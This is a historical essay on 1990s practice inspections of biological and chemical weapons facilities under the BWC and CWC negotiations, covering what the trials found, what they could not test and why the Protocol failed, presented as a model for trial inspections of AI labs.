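# Practice inspections of biological facilities in the 1990s as a model for trial inspections of AI labs

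## Why states practised inspections before they had a treaty

A practice inspection is a rehearsal of an arms-control inspection. A team visits a working site with the consent of its owner and its government and asks for the access that real inspectors would need, but its findings have no legal consequences. In the 1990s Britain and several other states held practice inspections at vaccine plants, drug-research sites and defence laboratories. They wanted to find out, before any treaty required on-site inspections, whether inspectors could use them to check a ban on biological weapons. No treaty obliges the companies that develop the most capable AI models to admit inspectors either, so a government that wants to learn how such an inspection would go would have to start in much the same way.

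The ban on biological weapons was already two decades old. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain microbes or toxins unless both the kind and the amount have a "prophylactic, protective or peaceful" purpose. ("Prophylactic" here means for preventing disease.) Government experts later adopted this test in VEREX's *Report* (1993). The treaty also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

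Whether the microbes themselves are allowed therefore depends on what they are for. A fermenter, the steel vessel in which a company grows bacteria for a vaccine, can grow the same bacteria for a weapon. A defence laboratory may need a live pathogen to test a vaccine or a detector. An inspector who finds anthrax in a freezer has to work out whether the amount, the equipment, the records and the staff's explanations fit the site's stated purpose before concluding that there is a violation. A weapons programme will also not be labelled as one. *Verifying the BWC* (Revill, 2023) recalls a Dutch remark from 1992 that nobody was naive enough to expect a signboard reading "Center for the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons".

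The BWC has no inspection system. Its members had only a voluntary exchange of information, which few took seriously. More than 130 states belonged to the treaty by 1993, but according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, only 58 had ever taken part in the exchange and just 12 had contributed to all seven rounds. The 1991 Gulf War raised international alarm about Iraq's biological weapons programme. According to Revill, Borrie and Lennane's *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022), the war and the end of the Cold War sped up the negotiation of a chemical weapons treaty with detailed inspections, and some governments saw a chance to do the same for biology. They did not succeed. In October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* still had "measures on compliance and verification" among its topics.

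### The expert study of 1992–93

In September 1991 the BWC's members set up a group of government experts and deliberately limited its job to identifying and examining possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Nearly everyone calls the group VEREX, because its official title began with the words "Ad Hoc Group" and is easily confused with that of the 1995 negotiating body. It met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993, chaired by the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth.

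The experts drew up a list of 21 measures. Twelve needed no inspection of a site, and the experts were pessimistic about most of these. Satellites were unlikely to detect a violation, because microbiological work has no distinctive outward signs. Sampling outside a site's boundary carried a high risk of both false positives and false negatives. Declarations, meaning a state's or a site's written account of its relevant activities, would give a useful baseline, but the experts doubted that any nation would declare a prohibited activity.

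The other nine measures put people or instruments on the site. Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, gives the final list:

- exchange visits under international arrangements
- interviewing
- visual inspection
- identification of key equipment
- auditing, which means checking records, electronic data and manuals against the declared purpose
- sampling and identification
- medical examination
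- continuous monitoring by instruments
- continuous monitoring by personnel

The practice inspections later used these measures. The experts first assessed each one on paper against six criteria. Three concerned effectiveness: how much information the measure provides and fails to provide, whether inspectors can use it to tell prohibited activity from permitted activity, and whether it can settle doubts about compliance. The other three concerned burden: the staff and equipment required; the financial, legal and safety implications; and the effect on research and industry, including the confidentiality of commercial proprietary information (trade secrets).

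VEREX agreed that states could not rely on any single measure to decide whether a country was breaking the treaty. It had more hope for combinations of measures and worked through five as examples, including one that combined interviews, visual inspection, equipment identification, auditing and sampling on site. The experts thought some combinations might achieve more than the same measures used separately, but others might make the measures' limitations worse. They did not try to assess every possible combination.

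Discussion in Geneva and a table of capabilities and limitations could not easily show whether an interview and a production record together would convince a sceptical microbiologist. By September 1993 the VEREX experts had a little practical evidence, from a Dutch-Canadian trial at a large vaccine facility and a British one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The countries involved told the other delegations that access had not compromised commercial confidentiality. They were assessing their own trials, however, and VEREX still listed the protection of trade secrets as a matter for further work.

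### From study to negotiation

VEREX had no power to propose a treaty, but its mandate let a majority of BWC members call a conference to consider its report, and a majority did. The BWC Special Conference met in Geneva from 19 to 30 September 1994, again with Tóth presiding, and its *Draft Final Report* (1994) lists 79 participating member states.

Delegations arrived wanting different amounts of inspection, as several of their papers quoted by Pearson show. Germany, on behalf of the European Union, asked for "information visits" to declared facilities, short-notice inspections and investigations of alleged use. Brazil pointed out that states would probably have to declare a very large number of facilities. It wanted to keep routine inspections to a minimum and use friendlier "validation visits" to help states get their declarations right. The United States wanted on-site measures that would,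 among other things, strengthen confidence in the information states exchanged.

They agreed on a new Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument, which became known as the Protocol. Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce the group's mandate, which was hedged. The group was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures", to be included "as appropriate". Measures should cover all relevant facilities and activities, and be reliable, cost-effective, non-discriminatory and as non-intrusive as possible. These requirements conflict, because letting inspectors see more rooms and records makes a visit more reliable but also more intrusive. The mandate left the negotiators to find the balance. Verification was also only part of their work; Revill and colleagues count definitions, confidence-building measures and international cooperation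 as the other components of the package.

The Ad Hoc Group held a procedural meeting in January 1995 and began substantive talks that July. It met for 24 sessions before the negotiations collapsed in 2001.

### What the chemical treaty offered as a model

The negotiators had a detailed example in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The CWC provides for two main kinds of inspection, and the difference between them shaped the debate over biological inspections.

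A routine inspection checks a site that a state has declared. Nobody has to suspect anything. The CWC sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, running roughly from substances with few uses outside weapons to bulk industrial chemicals, and both the threshold for an inspection and the inspectors' access depend on the list. Pearson sets out the rules, here in simplified form:

| Type of facility | Amount that makes a site liable to inspection | Access during a routine inspection |
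|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | Automatic at declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | Automatic in specified areas of declared plants; beyond them, for clarification or under managed access |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | Automatic in specified areas of declared plants; beyond them, by agreement |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | Automatic to the plant site; managed access inside plants |

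Managed access is a set of rules that lets a site protect its secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. For instance, staff may cover a piece of equipment with a sheet, or let the inspectors pick a few production records at random instead of handing over all the records.

A challenge inspection begins when one state suspects another of a violation and asks for inspectors to go in at short notice, possibly to an undeclared site. Britain argued for such inspections in *Verification and Compliance* (1984), saying that regular visits to declared plants would not necessarily reveal a violation. The GAO, the American government's auditor, described the typical case in *Arms Control* (1991) as a suspicion that a member was using undeclared facilities for chemical weapons.

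Negotiators could not simply copy the table for biology. Bacteria multiply, so a threshold in grams or tonnes is much less useful for a culture than for a nerve agent, and VEREX had already found it difficult to agree on lists of agents, types and quantities. A British paper of July 1995, which Pearson quotes at length, warned that "bean counting" of agents and equipment with both peaceful and hostile uses would not strengthen the treaty. Inspectors would have to judge whether what they heard and saw was consistent and plausible. That is much more subjective than weighing a stockpile, and I think this is the main reason governments wanted to watch inspectors try it.

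Non-challenge visits, which took inspectors to a declared site without implying an accusation, were a middle ground between challenge inspections and no inspections. Delegates took a while to settle on the idea, and their 1995 papers referred to validation visits, information visits and routine inspections, with overlapping meanings. By July 1996 the European Union was arguing for a small number of non-challenge visits at 24 hours' notice. According to Pearson, the EU accepted that such a visit was unlikely to uncover concrete evidence of weapons work, but argued that inspectors might notice two members of staff giving different accounts of the same equipment, which would justify a closer look. It also argued that visits would make it harder for a state to hide a weapons programme behind a legitimate vaccine plant. Britain added that a treaty with challenge inspections alone would make it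 too difficult to get inspectors on site, since requesting a challenge inspection is a serious political act.

Other delegations were less convinced. According to the official summary of the July 1996 session, a key question was whether these visits would be "cost-effective and useful". In September the draft language on them was still in square brackets, which mark text that delegations have not yet agreed on.

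### Where the idea of rehearsal came from

The chemical negotiators had faced the same kind of doubt several years earlier, and had begun to address it by running trial inspections. West Germany ran a trial of a routine inspection on 9 February 1989 at a multi-purpose plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical, following a working paper on trial inspections from the previous September. The West German report appears in the papers of the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the Geneva body that negotiated the CWC.

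Britain tested the harder case, challenge inspections, which the host could not refuse and which could in principle go anywhere, including a nuclear weapons site with no connection to chemical weapons. In June 1989 the Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that Britain was running trial inspections at military facilities to test the concept, so that negotiators could draft provisions that worked (Hansard, 1989). Britain carried out six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years. It published the results in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990), a 25-page paper dated 11 July 1990, while the treaty was still under negotiation.

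Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation, writes in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that early hosts made inspectors argue for every small increase in access. When the inspectors finally got into a building and found it completely empty, they demanded more, because the hosts' way of protecting their secrets had made them look guilty.

The remedy was random selective access. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose 20% of the visible bunkers to enter. Staff first masked sensitive features inside, and the hosts' representatives could be checked on their way in and out to show that they were removing nothing. At a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about forty zones and again offered access to up to 20% of them. They shrouded objects too small to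 hold anything relevant to the chemical treaty. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper the team still could not work out the building's purpose.

Cooper also held that the free choice of zones "to all intents and purposes" ruled out chemical weapons in any of them, but the odds are weaker than that. If a host had hidden weapons in one zone out of forty, inspectors who picked eight at random would miss them four times out of five. With weapons in five zones, they would still miss all of them about 31% of the time. Random choice works well against a large stockpile, and a one-in-five risk of exposure may deter a cautious government, but inspectors would usually miss a small hidden store on a single visit.

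Preparation mattered as much as any technique. Cooper advised hosts to decide in advance the smallest part of a missile or room that they had to hide, then to offer restricted access and allow more, step by step, up to that limit. His other precautions include locking papers in safes, logging off computers and, "most prosaic and therefore most easily overlooked", controlling what staff say.

Other states quickly took up the method. France reported a first practice challenge inspection at an army ammunition depot in August 1990, and Canada reported its second national trial, at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Quebec, on the same day. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a joint British-German report on two practice challenge inspections in February 1991 and a British report on civil chemical plants that June.

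This work and VEREX's criteria raised four questions that a biological rehearsal had to answer. Could a team carry out a visit in the time available and under the site's safety rules? Would the visit tell the inspectors anything that the declaration had not? How much staff time and production would the site lose? Would the site's commercial and military secrets stay safe? Britain's stated aims for its chemical programme mostly reflected the host's concerns. The defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament in November 1990 that the purpose was to test Britain's ability to demonstrate compliance while protecting its national security interests, and to draw lessons for the Geneva talks (Hansard, 1990). The aims he named did not include measuring how often inspectors would catch a cheat.

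The biological trials began while VEREX was still at work and continued alongside the Ad Hoc Group. Britain summarised its biological practice programme in September 1994, the month of the Special Conference and some months before the Ad Hoc Group first met. The programme's earliest lessons were therefore available before anyone started drafting the Protocol.

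## How the practice inspections were run and what they found

### The British programme

By September 1994 Britain had run four practice inspections at biotechnology, pharmaceutical and vaccine sites. *United Kingdom BTWC Practice Compliance Inspection (PCI) Programme* (United Kingdom, 1994) describes them together, without naming the companies. ("BTWC" is another abbreviation for the BWC.) Britain was most interested in difficult cases, meaning large, flexible plants that made several products, could handle dangerous microbes and had valuable trade secrets.

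The practice inspections of biological facilities were meant to test how well inspectors could check compliance, and to identify the problems that companies and the host government would face. They were also meant to establish whether a company could show enough of its buildings and documents to demonstrate compliance without unacceptable damage to its business. Testing effectiveness was an explicit aim, unlike in Hamilton's account of the earlier chemical programme.

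The results were mostly encouraging. Companies could usually allow a lot of physical access. The inspectors' requests conflicted with trade secrecy only occasionally, in a few commercially important areas that differed from site to site, and even then the inspectors could usually get their answer indirectly. Team size, escorts, translation and safety caused no serious difficulty. The main burden on the companies was the time managers spent on the inspection.

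Britain concluded that a team with enough access could be confident that a site was not hiding illegal work, though the amount of access needed varied by site. Confidence rose sharply when documents and explanations agreed and made technical and commercial sense across as much of the site's activity as possible. Interviews, records audits and visual checks of key equipment reinforced one another, but any one of them alone was worth little or nothing. VEREX had already reached a milder version of this conclusion on paper.

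Britain also warned that inspectors can detect signs of a violation but have difficulty getting unambiguous evidence of one, so they would need evidence about all of a site's work before judging it. The warning is a little inconsistent with the confidence, since inspecting four presumably innocent companies could not show how convincing a guilty one might be.

Britain carried this standard over to the future treaty in its July 1995 paper on information visits, the one that warned against "bean counting". Pearson quotes five benefits that Britain expected from visits:

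- checking declarations against the site itself, which would encourage states to fill them in accurately
- making a country's microbiological work more transparent
- learning how its rules on safety, genetic engineering and manufacturing quality operate in practice
- helping governments that had trouble with their declarations
- deterring states that might want a weapon

Britain added that visits would not work in isolation. They needed declarations before them and the possibility of a challenge inspection behind them.

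### The trials that followed

The Ad Hoc Group received reports of at least eight more trials between 1996 and 2000. Canada, Australia and a joint British-Brazilian team reported in the same week of July 1996, and their papers are among the 38 listed in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1996). Britain later submitted its *Report of a visit to a pharmaceutical research facility* (United Kingdom, 1998).

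Later trials followed the changing language of the draft Protocol. By the summer of 1998 the draft provided for "random visits" to declared sites. *Report of a trial random visit to a biopharmaceutical production facility* (Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, 1998) describes a trial of one, and Austria's *Report on an international trial random visit* (1998) describes another. Switzerland's *Report on a trial inspection based on a random visit* (1999) describes a third, at a vaccine plant. In mid-1999 "transparency visit" entered the draft as an alternative name, and Spain used it in its *Report on a trial transparency visit to a biological defensive facility* (2000).

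| Who reported | Site | What they rehearsed | Date of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Four biotechnology, pharmaceutical and vaccine sites | Practice compliance inspections | September 1994 |
| Canada | Defence research establishment | Non-challenge visit | July 1996 |
| Brazil and the United Kingdom | Instituto Butantan, São Paulo | Non-challenge visit | July 1996 |
| Australia | Commercial biotechnology company | Routine inspection | July 1996 |
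| United Kingdom | Pharmaceutical research facility | Visit | January 1998 |
| Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden | Biopharmaceutical production plant | Random visit | August 1998 |
| Austria | Site in Austria | International random visit, 10–11 August 1998 | September 1998 |
| Switzerland | Vaccine production plant | Random visit | June 1999 |
| Spain | Biological defence facility | Transparency visit | March 2000 |

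The three trials of July 1996 had somewhat different aims. Canada tested whether a non-challenge visit to a defence laboratory was practicable, and found that it was. Australia tested whether a routine inspection could verify a company's declaration and deter cheating, and how much it would disrupt the business. Its team was satisfied that an inspection need not interrupt production or expose confidential information. Australia also judged, from this single trial, that routine inspections would deter violators "by imposing a substantial risk of discovery".

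Britain and Brazil had the broader aim of testing whether a visit to the Instituto Butantan, a biomedical institute, could both reassure other states and encourage scientific cooperation. They reported that even a short time on site gave the inspectors a much better understanding of the institute's work, without harming commercial interests or greatly inconveniencing the staff. They also said the visit produced information that a declaration could not provide, "no matter how detailed and comprehensive", and that the VEREX measures had "worked exceptionally well in combination".

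These accounts call for some caution because the governments were assessing their own trials, and Pearson, who quotes all three, was writing to persuade negotiators to include visits. For example, he says the Canadian paper leaves a "clear impression" that the trial had confirmed the value of such visits, but concedes that Canada did not explicitly state this.

### Preparing a visit

*The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* (Dando, 1998) describes the procedure for a random visit in the July 1998 draft of the Protocol. The procedure was fairly complete, though many details were still in square brackets. Together, the draft and the trials show how a visit would go from start to finish.

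The organisers first had to find a willing site. Canada and Spain chose defence facilities, while Britain, Australia, the Nordic states and Switzerland chose industrial sites of the kind where trade secrets were the main worry. A company considering an invitation could learn from the British programme what burden to expect. Britain thought the demand on senior managers' time was perhaps the most serious problem in a short-notice inspection of a commercial site.

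The host then had to prepare. Britain advised companies to identify their sensitive objects and data, sort them by sensitivity, and plan how to show inspectors around them. This could greatly reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of losing a secret.

No state yet had to submit a declaration under the Protocol, so a rehearsal needed a mock one. The form in the 1998 draft had 21 questions about each relevant activity at a site. Many required only a yes or no, such as whether the work involved vaccines, genetic modification, or production in fermenters. Others called for a range instead of an exact figure. A site would report whether its high-containment rooms covered up to 30 square metres, 31 to 100, or more than 100. It would give its yearly use of tissue culture medium as up to a thousand litres, thousands of litres, or tens of thousands. The drafters wanted to keep trade secrets out of the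 form because every member state would receive it.

After its trial, Canada concluded that a visit was unlikely to go well without clear, coherent declaration forms. Inspectors who start from a vague question can spend hours on a discrepancy that turns out to be a misunderstanding. Britain and Brazil found that a visit let the two sides discuss the declaration and correct its omissions and mistakes. They also gave the negotiators a joint list of equipment for the forms.

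The draft limited the team to four or six people (the negotiators had not settled which), all from the permanent staff of the future inspection organisation. According to *The Emerging Protocol* (Pearson, 1999), the body that enforces the CWC planned to use teams of similar size for chemical inspections, with three or four inspectors for a Schedule 1 site and five for a Schedule 2 or 3 site.

States disagreed about who the inspectors should be. Britain argued for full-time professionals, who would have the same training and the necessary vaccinations and could set off quickly. It also reported that industry had an "overriding preference" for them because they posed much less risk to commercial secrets. South Africa proposed a separate system of voluntary confidence-building visits by experts nominated by governments. Canada warned in 1997 that an international team could not simply arrive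 in an unfamiliar country and start work, because industrial practice varies between firms and countries, which is a good reason to hold joint trials like the one in São Paulo.

Delegations also disagreed about how much notice to give. The European Union wanted 24 hours, to deter cheating and possibly catch a violator off guard. By 1997, Pearson noticed that delegations were putting less emphasis on speed, and he thought they were right. He argued that a visit to clear up an ambiguity would go better if the host had time to prepare and bring in the relevant experts, and that random visits could achieve most of their purposes without surprise. Longer notice would also help with the problem the British had with managers' time. But it would give a dishonest site longer to hide evidence, which seems a bigger drawback for a treaty meant to deter cheating than Pearson acknowledges.

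### On the site

A visit under the 1998 draft could last up to 48 hours unless both sides agreed to extend it. Austria's trial took two days. The CWC gives inspectors 24 hours at a Schedule 3 plant, but Pearson explains that this period begins only after the opening briefing and often a tour of the site, so in practice they stay about two days. With a day's travel each way, inspectors spend half their time travelling.

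When the team arrived, the host could examine its equipment, and the host's representatives would stay with the inspectors throughout. The team's mandate was limited to confirming that the declaration was consistent with the Protocol. Its main methods were looking around, identifying key equipment, interviewing staff and auditing records.

Looking around the plant was the easiest part of an inspection to arrange, but biological plants have areas that visitors should not enter. The British companies sometimes wanted to restrict access for safety or good manufacturing practice, as well as secrecy. Britain advised against interrupting production or entering sterile areas when inspectors could get their answer another way.

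Records often substituted for direct access. Britain found no insurmountable obstacle to showing inspectors some of a company's documents, and considered such documents crucial when the team could not enter or see into a room. It also found few problems with giving inspectors access to staff, and recommended that they be free, where possible, to interview any employee, with suitable safeguards.

Canada found that "cross-referencing of data" was the most effective way to clear up apparent discrepancies and build confidence. As a hypothetical example, a team could compare the amount of culture medium a plant buys with the size of its fermenters, the batches in its production log and an operator's description of a normal week. A company can easily prepare one misleading document, but it is harder to make all four sources agree, particularly if the inspectors choose whom to interview.

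Production records can be useful to competitors, so the company in the Australian trial used random selective access, which let inspectors see a random selection of the records instead of the full set. The company kept most of its records private but could not count on steering the inspectors towards innocent ones. As with the zones at the British nuclear sites, however, a small sample can easily miss a single suspicious batch.

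By 1998 the draft Protocol allowed a host to use most of the techniques from the chemical trials. The host could also limit how long inspectors stayed in an area. In exceptional cases, and if it gave its reasons, it could limit how many inspectors went in or the angle from which they looked. It could mark information as a trade secret and ask the inspection organisation to give that information the strictest protection.

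None of this fully solves a problem that Britain noticed in its own programme, which is that facts that are harmless individually can be commercially sensitive in combination. A sheet over a machine protects the machine, but it doesn't stop inspectors from combining facts as they spend two days cross-checking purchases, batch sizes and staff accounts. This cross-checking worked best for verification, but it is also the method most likely to expose commercially sensitive information in this way.

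The 1998 draft differed most from the early British advice in its rules on sampling. Britain thought that portable kits for identifying dangerous microbes would be extremely useful, especially if they gave results almost immediately. It suggested that hosts offer their own laboratories for identifying other organisms, because samples kept on site could not be used to take commercial information away. The draft allowed sampling only if the site offered it, and the site's staff could then do the work while the inspectors watched. This protected companies well, but it also let a host with something to hide refuse sampling.

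At the end of a visit, the team would send its draft report to the host state, which could comment on it and restrict its circulation if necessary. The trials had no inspection organisation behind them, and the states involved wrote the brief accounts that went to Geneva. The United Kingdom covered its four inspections in three pages, and Spain described its defence facility in four pages.

### How the negotiators received the results

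The argument continued after the trials of July 1996. Pearson complained that the official summary of that session, which included the question of whether such visits would be "cost-effective and useful", did not seem to reflect the successful trials that delegations had just heard about. Stephen Pattison of the United Kingdom, whose government had co-run one of the trials, was the diplomat responsible for that part of the talks, so the summary's cool tone probably came more from doubts among the delegations than from any hostility on the drafter's part.

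Some delegations doubted that the visits would be effective or worth the money, and worried about the burden on industry and the loss of trade secrets. The advocates had a reasonable answer about the burden. Dando cites estimates that each European Union country would probably declare tens of facilities, not hundreds, and that non-defence sites would receive about 80 visits a year worldwide, an average of one per member state every two years. The future organisation would also need inspectors on standby for investigations, so sending them on visits in the meantime would add little to the cost.

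The case that inspections could protect commercial secrets was weaker. Pearson wrote that there "should be no risk" to commercial proprietary information. After running practice inspections, Britain had said more cautiously that preparation could reduce the risk but not eliminate it. A company deciding whether to support the Protocol had good reason to prefer Britain's assessment.

The trials may have had more influence on the offer of technical help. In September 1999 the Non-Aligned Movement and other states proposed that a host could ask to extend a random visit by up to three days for advice or assistance. *Visits* (Pearson, 1999) says that the British-Brazilian trial had demonstrated the benefits of such an extension. The offer of help gave countries with no biological defence programme a practical reason to welcome inspectors.

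However, the same proposal left open the option of restricting random visits to biodefence sites and laboratories with the highest level of biological containment. This would have exempted most commercial plants, although much of the work in the trials had gone into showing that such plants could be visited. Pearson objected that many countries had neither type of site and so would never receive a random visit.

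The chemical weapons inspectorate also held practice challenge inspections at a British military site in about 1999, two years after its treaty took effect. It held another at a commercial plant in Brazil. In 2004, after the Protocol negotiations had collapsed, CSIS, a Washington think tank, published a report in which American industry experts set out new plans for biological trial inspections, with protocols and evaluation forms. Some BWC members later turned to voluntary peer-review visits. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) describes one of these, a German exercise on military biodefence research held in Munich in August 2016.

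## What the trials could not test, and why no inspection treaty followed

Every company and laboratory that hosted a biological trial had agreed to do so, and most of the governments that reported one already wanted visits in the Protocol. At the 1994 Special Conference, Brazil and Australia asked for some form of visit, and Canada backed a similar request from the European Union. Britain made its own case in 1995. Pearson records that by the time Austria and Switzerland reported their trials, they had joined five other states in proposing treaty language for random visits. A company that expected to do badly would probably not have volunteered, and a government that had spent years arguing for visits had little reason to dwell on a trial that went wrong. This doesn't mean that anyone misreported what happened.

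A bigger problem is that, as far as anyone knew, the sites had no violations for inspectors to find. Organisers can get around this by planting a harmless mock violation and seeing whether the inspectors find it. Pearson's summaries of the Canadian, Australian and British-Brazilian trials don't mention any planted violations. *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a CSIS report by American industry experts, suggested planting "evidence" in the trials it proposed. It used two of the earlier trial reports as models for writing up results, but cited no earlier trial as a precedent for planting anything. An unpublished trial may have included a planted violation, but none of these accounts gives a detection rate.

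Without a planted violation, a trial shows only how inspectors treat an honest site. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a foreign plant is hiding weapons work, and suppose inspectors always clear honest plants. If they miss one guilty plant in five, a clean report lowers the government's estimate from 10% to about 2%. If they miss nine in ten, the estimate falls only to about 9%. After a trial at an honest site, both kinds of inspector would have sent the same favourable report to Geneva. There were also only about a dozen trials. Even if inspectors had found a planted violation in all twelve, their true detection rate could plausibly have been as low as 78%.

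The hosts were also cooperative. CSIS's experts wanted later trials to include the kinds of obstruction inspectors had met in real arms-control work, such as a fire that closes part of the site just before the visit, managers who are mysteriously unavailable, or a lost key. They left these out of the first trials to avoid frightening companies away.

Britain's chemical trials had already shown that inspectors can make mistakes. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) reports the lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office drew from them, including his warning to inspectors that "it is easy to miss important clues". Teams also became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful.

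### The European Union's argument from deterrence

Much of the European Union's July 1996 argument for visits was about how a cheating government would respond to the risk of one. The argument did not depend on inspectors finding concrete proof.

A government secretly developing biological weapons would prefer to work inside a declared plant, which gives it an excuse to buy equipment and hire experts. The prospect of short-notice visits would force it to hide the weapons work more carefully. A challenge inspection would reveal what its accusers suspected, so it would know what to clean up, whereas a non-challenge visit might find it unprepared. Even an inconclusive visit would familiarize inspectors with the site, which would make any later challenge inspection more effective.

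This argument is sensible, and it doesn't require a high detection rate on each visit, but it does require the government to take the risk of a visit seriously. On Dando's estimate of one visit per member state every two years, a plant in a country with 30 declared non-defence sites could expect a visit about once in 60 years. A five-year weapons programme there would have roughly an 8% chance of being visited at all, and the inspectors would still have to notice something. That risk might be enough to deter a cautious government, but the trials could not show whether it would. A bolder government could also move the work to an undeclared site, since random visits covered only declared ones.

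### What inspectors faced in Iraq

Iraq hosted inspections while actually hiding a biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq was given 15 days to declare what it had, and UNSCOM could inspect any other site it chose. For more than four years, Iraq still denied ever having had an offensive biological programme. It admitted to one on 1 July 1995, after the inspectors had gathered evidence against it.

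The monitoring that followed was much more extensive than anything the Ad Hoc Group was considering. Pearson reports that UNSCOM regularly monitored 86 biological sites and made more than 150 visits to them in six months. That is about 300 a year in one country, nearly four times Dando's estimate for non-defence sites worldwide. Resident teams in Baghdad kept inventories of equipment with both peaceful and military uses. They also had aerial surveillance, remote sensors, tags and seals, and notices of Iraqi imports. In April 1997 they were still finding such equipment at sites Iraq should have declared.

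The Protocol would have given inspectors far less. Under the 2001 draft, four inspectors would have spent two days at a declared site after giving two weeks' notice, according to CSIS. The draft also provided for investigations of suspected violations, but these would have needed a vote by an executive council of member states, according to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues.

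People drew opposite lessons from the inspections in Iraq. Pearson thought they showed that regular visits combined with declarations were an essential tool. Christopher Shays, who chaired a congressional hearing on the Protocol in September 2000, thought they showed "how easily a focused enforcement program can be frustrated". The European Union was right that inspectors could make progress without immediate proof, but in Iraq this took years and depended on powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, so it is weak evidence of what four people could learn in two days.

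Experience in Iraq also showed a weakness in judging a site by whether the explanation given for its work is plausible. Pearson notes that Iraqi scientists handled dangerous microbes differently from British and American scientists, who included many of the chief inspectors. Iraq's nuclear programme had also enriched uranium by a method that other countries had long abandoned. An inspector who expects a weapons programme to follow normal Western practice could overlook a real one, or mistake unfamiliar safety habits for evidence of guilt. Most of the trials took place in rich Western countries, where this problem was less likely to arise.

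Defectors described a Soviet biological weapons programme that had employed more than 65,000 people at over 50 facilities. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, Britain and the United States arranged reciprocal inspections with Russia, but these ended acrimoniously in 1994. CSIS reported ten years later that Russia had still not opened a handful of its military biological sites to outsiders.

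### The American drug industry's objections

The trials did not settle the argument in Geneva. Pearson criticised the unenthusiastic official summary of July 1996, but he also blamed how advocates had presented the case for visits, because delegates were using "non-challenge visit" for three different kinds of visit and no state had set out the whole case in one paper. By November 1998 the draft Protocol contained 3,200 disputed passages.

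The most influential commercial opposition came from PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug companies. In August 2000, its representatives wrote a joint paper (Klotz et al.) with members of the Federation of American Scientists, which supported visits. Both sides accepted annual declarations and challenge investigations, and agreed that a site's managers, not the government, should decide what inspectors could see. But PhRMA thought non-challenge visits were not worth the risk to trade secrets and a company's reputation.

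The worries about theft and reputation both had some basis. A drug company may have invested heavily in a single strain of bacteria, which is small enough to steal. And if inspectors looking for biological weapons visit a vaccine plant at random, the public may mistake the visit for an accusation. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* quotes a 1998 PhRMA paper that raised another worry, the cost of regulation, which the association said would affect the price of medicines. PhRMA also doubted that any site inspection could detect a violation, and the trials had not produced the evidence to answer that.

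The argument about secrecy was weaker. CSIS's experts, who had spent their careers in the industry, compared their proposed trial inspections with those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. FDA inspectors can see the whole facility and do not allow staff to cover equipment. The trials would have lasted longer and involved more people, but companies could have covered equipment and denied access to sensitive areas. A company might still trust American officials more than an international team.

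Experience with the chemical treaty was also reassuring. Susan Koch of the Defense Department told the September 2000 hearing that her department's sites had hosted 270 inspections, visits and rotations of resident monitors since 1997. As far as the department knew, none had disclosed sensitive information. PhRMA had declined an invitation to testify, according to the hearing transcript (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001).

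### The trials that Congress ordered

Congress had already called for better evidence in a law of November 1999, the National Security and Corporate Fairness under the Biological Weapons Convention Act. The law required the president to conduct trial investigations and visits at industrial, government and academic sites, after which the government had to analyse the benefits and risks of inspections. Congress was sympathetic to the companies, and warned in the law that losing a strain during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

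The United States had some experience to build on, since its Department of Energy had published the results of an exercise at its own sites in June 1998. But according to CSIS, both the Clinton and Bush administrations ignored the law. The industry experts were astonished that the United States had negotiated for years without data from field trials, and they compared this to marketing a drug without testing it.

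In May 2001, two months before the talks collapsed, the Stimson Center's *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol* called for more field trials before negotiators concluded an agreement. It urged the US government and the US drug and biotechnology industries to test the inspection methods fully, and warned that a Protocol with unreliable methods could weaken the ban on biological weapons. This criticism was awkward for supporters of the draft because the Stimson Center wanted inspections but thought the negotiators were moving too fast.

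### Why the United States rejected the draft

The chairman of the Ad Hoc Group tried to break the deadlock in the spring of 2001 with a compromise text. The United States rejected it on 25 July. The American statement, which Dando and Whitby quote, said that the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would "do little to deter" countries seeking biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

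According to CSIS, the United States also objected to the Protocol because it feared that countries such as Iran would use membership to demand an end to export controls on biological equipment and materials. That December, the American official John Bolton called for ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the chairman suspended the conference for a year.

Some of the draft's weakness came from attempts to meet the concerns of the United States and its companies. At the 2000 hearing, Koch said that the on-site activities Washington supported would be "less intrusive" and far fewer than those under the chemical treaty. Ten months later a new administration rejected the draft, partly because its measures could not verify compliance. Even CSIS's experts, who strongly favoured inspections, gave the draft a "D". They feared that short visits by small teams would show that a plant could make weapons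 but not whether it did.

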